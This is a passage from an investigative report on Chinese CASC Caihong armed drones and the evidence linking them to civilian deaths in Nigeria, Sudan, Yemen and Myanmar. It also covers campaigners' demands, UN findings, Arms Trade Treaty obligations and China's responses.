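Nigeria's air force flies the CH-3A, the same model as Myanmar, and has used it against the jihadist group Boko Haram since about 2015. On 3 December 2023, a military drone struck the village of Tudun Biri, in Kaduna State, as people celebrated the Muslim festival of Mawlud. Drone Wars UK records at least 85 civilians killed and 80 wounded. Its upper figure for the dead is 120 in one column and 150 in the description beside it.

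The Nigerian army admitted the strike and called it a mistake. The air force denied any part in it and pointed out that it was not the only organisation flying armed drones in the north-west.

That denial makes a CH-3A less likely, since the air force is the service known to operate them, but the army could have had access to aircraft that do not appear in public inventories. Nigeria had also bought TB2s from Turkey. Without the army's flight records or identifiable fragments, the evidence shows only that a country with CH-3As killed at least 85 civilians with a drone of unknown type. Tudun Biri is strong evidence that Nigeria's drone operations are dangerous, but it does little to implicate CASC.

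### Sudan, where three Chinese companies get confused

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a blog by the Darfur Network for Human Rights, reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides had committed serious violations of the laws of war in their drone operations, some of them war crimes.

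In May 2025, Amnesty International published the best-known investigation of Chinese weapons in this war. Amnesty identified GB50A guided bombs from photographs of their remains and concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly passed them to the RSF, which the Emirates deny. Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company separate from CASC, made the bombs, so headlines about "Chinese drone bombs" in Sudan primarily concern Norinco.

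Amnesty named two drones in RSF service that could drop the bomb, the Wing Loong II and the FeiHong-95. Chengdu makes the Wing Loong II, but the FeiHong-95 comes from Aerospace Times Feihong, a CASC subsidiary. It is a CASC drone but not a Caihong, because the Caihong name belongs to a different branch of the group.

Amnesty identified the bomb with much more certainty than the aircraft that dropped it, because fragments of a GB50A cannot show which of the two drones released it. The investigation therefore supports a complaint against Norinco and gives reason to ask CASC about its FeiHong sales, but it is not evidence of harm by a Caihong.

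The Sudanese army is the more likely Caihong user. Published inventories usually list CH-3s and CH-4s among its drones, and Drone Wars UK attributes to it three strikes in Khartoum in early 2024. The first two, on 9 and 12 January, hit the same market and killed 23 and 18 civilians. The third, on 21 February, killed four. But the army was also flying Iranian Mohajer-6 drones by then, and Drone Wars UK does not specify in its entries which type the army used.

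### Saudi CH-4s and the war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia led a military coalition against Yemen's Houthi movement from 2015 and based CH-4s near the Yemeni border. The Houthis have displayed wreckage of CH-4s they said they had shot down. The wreckage is better evidence of use than any available for Myanmar's supposed CH-4s, because it places the aircraft over the war zone.

The coalition's air strikes killed thousands of civilians, but the weapons that investigators identified were usually bombs dropped by crewed jets, many of them American or British. For example, after a strike on a school bus in Dahyan killed about 40 boys in August 2018, munitions experts identified a fin from an American laser-guided bomb.

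The coalition had other Chinese drones besides the CH-4. The Emirates, its other leading member, flew Wing Loong IIs, and news reports linked one to the killing of the Houthi political leader Saleh al-Samad in April 2018. Saudi Arabia also had Wing Loongs. A Chinese missile fragment found in Yemen would therefore point to a CH-4 only if it came from a type of missile carried exclusively by CASC's drones.

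No public investigation appears to have made such a match for a strike that killed civilians. The CH-4s may also have found targets for the jets, but neither Saudi Arabia nor its partners have released mission records that would show it.

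## The calls to stop sales, and the answers from China and CASC

Burma Campaign UK objects to CASC's dealings with Myanmar's military, while a UN expert and many governments want all arms sales to the military to stop. Campaigners have not waited for proof linking a specific Caihong to a specific death. The call to stop all arms sales has much better evidence than the objection to CASC, but most of that evidence concerns jets, helicopters and bombs from other makers.

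### Two letters to CASC

On 30 October 2018 Burma Campaign UK sent a "notification letter" to Wu Yansheng, CASC's executive director and president. On 11 December it put CASC on its Dirty List, which names companies it accuses of doing business with Myanmar's military or of links to abuses in the country. This was a year after the army had driven roughly 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from their homes in Rakhine State, and more than two years before the coup. The group wrote again on 18 January 2022. It records no reply to either letter.

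The original complaint concerned the dozen CH-3As that Myanmar had received years earlier. The four sources that the group could have used in 2018 are all press articles, and two date from the weeks after the 2016 Facebook photograph. The group later added that CASC "has reportedly been selling" CH-2s and CH-4s since the coup. This charge is much more serious, because it would mean that CASC was supplying new aircraft to a military already at war with its own population.

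The evidence for this claim is poor. The newest item on Burma Campaign UK's source list is a January 2025 Straits Times article whose headline is about the military adopting its opponents' drone tactics, which suggests converted multicopters. In 2024, a resistance official had also used the names CH-2 and CH-4 for drones with six rotors. Reports of CH-4s in Myanmar are generally weak, and Burma Campaign UK offers no delivery date, contract or photograph.

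CASC has also kept quiet about the drones over the 2021 protests. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked about them and published the result as *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) did not respond*. CASC's silence means that nobody outside the company knows what conditions it attached to the sale or whether it still services the aircraft, though the silence is not an admission.

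Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council approved unanimously, a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products even if it has not contributed to the harm. It should also investigate the risks and tell people how it is dealing with them. CASC could argue that Myanmar's crews choose the targets, but that would not remove these responsibilities. No court enforces the principles, but under them CASC should at least have answered.

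### Demands on every supplier

On 18 June 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 119 to 1 to call on all states to prevent arms from reaching Myanmar. Belarus voted against, and 36 states, including China and Russia, abstained. Britain's representative was blunter at the Human Rights Council, saying that "no member state should sell arms to Myanmar," according to the UK government's *UN HCR53 Interactive Dialogue with Special Rapporteur on Myanmar* (2023).

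Two papers by Tom Andrews, then the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert (Special Rapporteur) on Myanmar, contain most of the detail about who supplies the military. *Enabling atrocities* (2022) lists Chinese deliveries since 2018, including JF-17 fighters, K-8 light attack jets, Y-12 transport planes and, reportedly, SY-400 ballistic missiles, but no drones. The missiles came from the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state company that is separate from CASC but easily mistaken for it.

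The drones in that 2022 paper are Russian, so it is not evidence of Chinese drone sales. A week before the coup, Russia announced a deal to supply Orlan-10E reconnaissance drones, which can carry laser designators. Press coverage concentrated on crewed aircraft. Reuters' *UN Myanmar expert says junta using new Russian, Chinese arms against civilians* (2022) led with Russian and Chinese fighter jets.

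Andrews returned to the subject in the UN Human Rights Council's *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* (2023), this time using shipping and customs records. They showed that at least $1 billion of arms, parts and materials reached Myanmar's military between the coup and December 2022, including $406 million from Russia and $267 million from China. *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* again attributes the attack drones to Russian suppliers. A Russian company sold the Austrian-designed Schiebel S-100 drone to a Myanmar firm, along with spare parts and training.

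The 2023 paper contains the best public evidence that CASC has traded with the military since the coup. It lists ALIT, CASC's export company, among the Chinese suppliers that each sent $5–10 million of goods directly to the military, about 2 to 4% of the Chinese total. To protect sources, Andrews published a single list of Chinese goods without showing which company sent what. The list includes parts for seven named types of aircraft and helicopter, but no drones or drone parts.

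ALIT's sales would have paid for one or two CH-3As at the $4 million each that Burma Campaign UK assumes, but the goods could just as well have been radios or truck parts, which are both on the list. Andrews also warned that the records probably understate trade from China by a large margin. The entry means that Myanmar's military was still a customer of CASC's after the coup, but it is not evidence of a drone sale. Campaigners should be asking CASC about this transaction.

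Myanmar's opposition has also asked China to stop arms deals. South China Morning Post's *Myanmar’s opposition foreign minister urges China to stop ‘arms deals’* quotes Zin Mar Aung of the National Unity Government, who said the government had written to Beijing and received an acknowledgement but "no substantive reply". In the same interview, Zin Mar Aung promised more drone assaults like a recent one on the capital. The resistance depends on Chinese drones too, mostly commercial ones, so it has reason to ask for an end to arms deals rather than to all drone exports.

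Other Chinese companies have attracted more specific complaints. In July 2025 Justice For Myanmar called for sanctions on Norinco, the company whose bombs Amnesty traced to Sudan. Resistance fighters had just published photographs of captured weapons crates, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar rights group urges action against Chinese weapons manufacturer NORINCO* (2025). Nobody has produced comparable evidence from a Caihong shipment.

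### Would stopping supply be justified?

The case for halting sales depends on four claims: Myanmar's military commits grave abuses, the drones contribute to them, the supplier knows this, and further supply would make things worse.

Few seriously dispute the abuses. In 2018 the UN Fact-Finding Mission found that the military had acted with genocidal intent against the Rohingya, and advised states not to authorise any arms transfers. The attacks since the coup are just as well documented. On 11 April 2023 a Russian-made jet dropped two bombs made in Myanmar on about 300 people at a ceremony in Pazigyi village, Sagaing, and two Russian-made helicopters then machine-gunned survivors and rescuers. At least 160 people died, according to the 2023 UN Human Rights Council paper.

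The evidence that the drones contributed to abuses is the weakest part of the case for stopping sales. A CH-3A flew over Mandalay during the protests, but nobody has publicly linked one to a death. Andrews had video of Chinese K-8 jets in attacks, but there is no equivalent video of the CH-3A.

The lack of a confirmed CH-3A strike in Myanmar is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hold CASC responsible for past deaths, because they have to show what its aircraft did. It is a much smaller problem for the demand to stop supply, because a government deciding whether to allow the next shipment only has to judge what the buyer would probably do with it. Myanmar's military already bombs villages from jets and smaller drones, and it would probably use armed CH-3As in the same way.

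CASC has received letters about Myanmar since 2018, and Andrews sent Beijing his initial findings in October 2021. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on the legal test. Under the Red Cross's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, a state must withhold weapons if past patterns lead it to expect that the buyer will use them for violations. The rule on states that assist another state's wrongdoing requires more certainty. As Andrews reads it in the 2022 UN Human Rights Council paper, the supplier must know of the wrongdoing or be virtually certain of it. Andrews concluded that China was virtually certain how Myanmar would use the jets. For drones, Beijing could hardly say it had no reason to expect misuse, but virtual certainty would be hard to prove while so little is known about how Myanmar uses its CH-3As.

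The benefit of a halt is also uncertain. Myanmar got its known CH-3As in the mid-2010s, so CASC could now withhold only missiles, spare parts, upgrades, training and new aircraft. The case for withholding missiles is clearest, because there is no sign that Myanmar can make a substitute for the laser-guided AR-1. Withholding spare parts would matter more as the aircraft age, although mechanics could keep some flying by taking parts from others.

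*‘Factory of Death’* (Myo Pyae, 2025) summarised a Special Advisory Council report that linked Myanmar's production of aerial bombs to the state-owned China South Industries Group and two of its subsidiaries. If a CH-3A can carry those bombs, it could remain armed even if CASC stopped supplying missiles.

Even grounding every CH-3A would not affect most of the drone war, because the military fights it mainly with modified commercial drones like those described in The Star's *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024). Russia could also sell the military more surveillance drones. Ending CASC's sales would probably save some lives, but far fewer than ending supplies of jet parts, aviation fuel or bomb-making materials. Campaigners therefore have reason to target those supplies as well, though this doesn't justify further sales by CASC.

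### What binds China

Only the UN Security Council can impose an arms embargo that binds every state, and it has not imposed one on Myanmar. China could veto any attempt. In December 2022 the Council adopted a resolution on Myanmar that called for an end to violence but did not mention arms transfers. The General Assembly's 2021 resolution is only a recommendation.

China is, however, a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect for it on 4 October 2020, four months before the coup. The treaty therefore does not apply to the original CH-3A sale. Two of its articles could block later ones:

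- Article 6 is a flat ban. A state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.
- Article 7 applies where Article 6 does not. The exporter must assess whether the arms could be used to "commit or facilitate" serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and must refuse if an overriding risk remains after any safeguards.

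The word "facilitate" matters for the Caihong drones because a drone that finds a village for a jet to bomb has facilitated the attack, even without firing. An exporter therefore could not dismiss the risk by describing the CH-3A as mainly a surveillance aircraft.

The treaty covers some kinds of supply much better than others:

| Possible supply to Myanmar | Covered by Articles 6 and 7? |
|---|---|
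| New CH-3A or CH-4 able to carry weapons | Very probably, as a combat aircraft |
| AR-1 missiles or guided bombs | Yes, as munitions (Article 3) |
| Spare parts and hardware upgrades | Only if exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble a covered weapon (Article 4) |
| Pilot or maintenance training | No |

The treaty very probably covers armed drones. It lists "combat aircraft" without mentioning drones, but the UN's disarmament office puts armed drones in the same group. The larger gap is in parts. The treaty would cover a complete set of components for a CH-3A, but it might not cover a replacement propeller or camera, the kind of small order an ageing fleet needs most.

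In the 2023 UN Human Rights Council paper, Andrews stated that China "continues to violate" the treaty, referring to the K-8s and Y-12s that Myanmar commissioned in December 2021 and the FTC-2000G jets delivered a year later. None of these aircraft came from CASC. The same reasoning would apply to a new armed Caihong, but only if there were evidence that China had authorised its transfer.

There is also no obvious way to enforce the treaty, because the exporting government makes the Article 7 assessment itself and no treaty body can overrule it. As another route, Andrews suggested that investigators examine whether the heads of Chinese arms companies had aided Myanmar's crimes. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over only a small part of those crimes, so a case would probably have to go through a national court willing to try crimes committed abroad.

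### Beijing's answers

China has mostly objected to the inquiry rather than to particular facts. When Andrews sent Beijing the draft findings for the 2022 paper, Chinese officials replied that the subject was outside his mandate. They did not comment on the listed transfers.

The foreign ministry repeated the objection a year later, when Sky News asked about arms sales and the killing of civilians. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Andrews had "overstepped his mandate" and accused him of "smears against normal arms trade between sovereign countries and misrepresentation of facts", but did not say which facts were wrong (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 18, 2023*, 2023). The US State Department then defended Andrews's work, according to VOA's *US Dismisses China's Rejection of UN Accusations of Arms Transfers to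 Myanmar*.

The objection about the mandate is weak, because the Human Rights Council had asked its expert to follow up the Fact-Finding Mission's recommendations, which included an arms embargo. Mao's phrase "normal arms trade" is a stronger defence, since states may buy weapons and no binding embargo forbids sales to Myanmar. But China has joined a treaty that prohibits some sales between sovereign governments, and Mao did not explain why these sales were permitted. Mao also came close to confirming that there was a trade.

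Beijing's reported answer on drones is different. Aung Thura (2025) wrote in the Irrawaddy article *‘Made in China’* that China had denied selling drones directly to the regime and suggested that the regime might have bought them through another country. The article does not quote the ministry, and it is about vertical take-off and agricultural drones, not Caihongs.

The denial is plausible for those aircraft, because commercial drones pass through many hands. Conflict Armament Research has documented a border company diverting components for military drones. Data from one captured drone showed that it had first flown in Tianjin, in northern China, but not who sold it. The denial is much less relevant to CASC. CASC exports its arms through ALIT, and a CH-3A needs a control truck and a trained crew, so a farm-equipment dealer could not plausibly have bought a dozen and passed them on.

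Beijing describes its general export policy in nearly the same words each time. Asked about foreign interest in Chinese equipment, including J-10 fighters, a defence ministry spokesperson called China's approach to military exports "prudent" and "responsible", according to Xinhua's *China says willing to share military gear achievements with friendly countries* (2025). The foreign ministry used the same two adjectives in April 2026 after Donald Trump threatened tariffs over alleged arms supplies to Iran, Xinhua's *China to strike back if US imposes additional tariffs* (2026) reported. It added that China strictly controlled such exports under its own laws and international obligations. These statements commit China to following its obligations, but they don't show how it applied them to any sale to Myanmar.

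China has responded much more specifically to another claim about its drones. After images spread of drones it had supposedly given to Cambodia during a border conflict with Thailand, its embassy in Bangkok called the claim "completely false". The Thaiger's *China denies drone donation claims in border conflict* reports the embassy's explanation that the pictures came from a flight demonstration in January, and names CATIC as the organiser. Neither Beijing nor CASC has given an answer about the CH-3As that journalists can check in the same way.

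### Sanctions for other reasons

The United States has penalised CASC and its subsidiaries several times, but has never given Myanmar as a reason. In June 2021 President Biden barred Americans from trading the shares of 59 Chinese companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists both CASC and Aerospace CH UAV, the subsidiary that makes the Caihong drones, as part of China's defence sector. In the same order, Biden condemned Chinese surveillance technology used for repression abroad, but the only companies under the surveillance heading were Hikvision and Huawei.

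Two US measures in 2022 were about missiles and technology. The US Department of State's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three Entities* (2022) imposed two years of sanctions on CASC's First Academy, which builds rockets. The sanctions blocked new export licences and US government contracts, and banned imports of the academy's products. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the Commerce Department put CASC units on its export blacklist in August, partly to stop China's military from using foreign civilian technology.

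The Pentagon again designated Aerospace CH UAV a Chinese military company in June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It cited the company's indirect ownership by the Chinese state and its ties to China's army. The designation bars the Pentagon from contracting with the company and, from June 2027, from buying its products through third parties. It carries no sanctions, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List* (2026). Its effect on Caihong exports is probably negligible, since the Pentagon was never likely to buy the drones.

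Measures against the buyer are more likely to affect a sale. In June 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Myanmar's defence ministry and two state banks that the military used to pay for weapons, according to VOA. A month earlier, Andrews had complained that governments did not coordinate such sanctions and that arms dealers easily evaded them through front companies.

China has moved closer to Myanmar's military. In *Too Little, Too Late*, Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung describe an increase in Chinese military aid, which they attribute to fear that the regime might collapse as Syria's had. China received Myanmar's foreign minister on an official visit in June 2026. At a regular press conference on June 3, 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described the two countries as "traditional friends". Neither China nor CASC has announced any restriction on Caihong sales to Myanmar.
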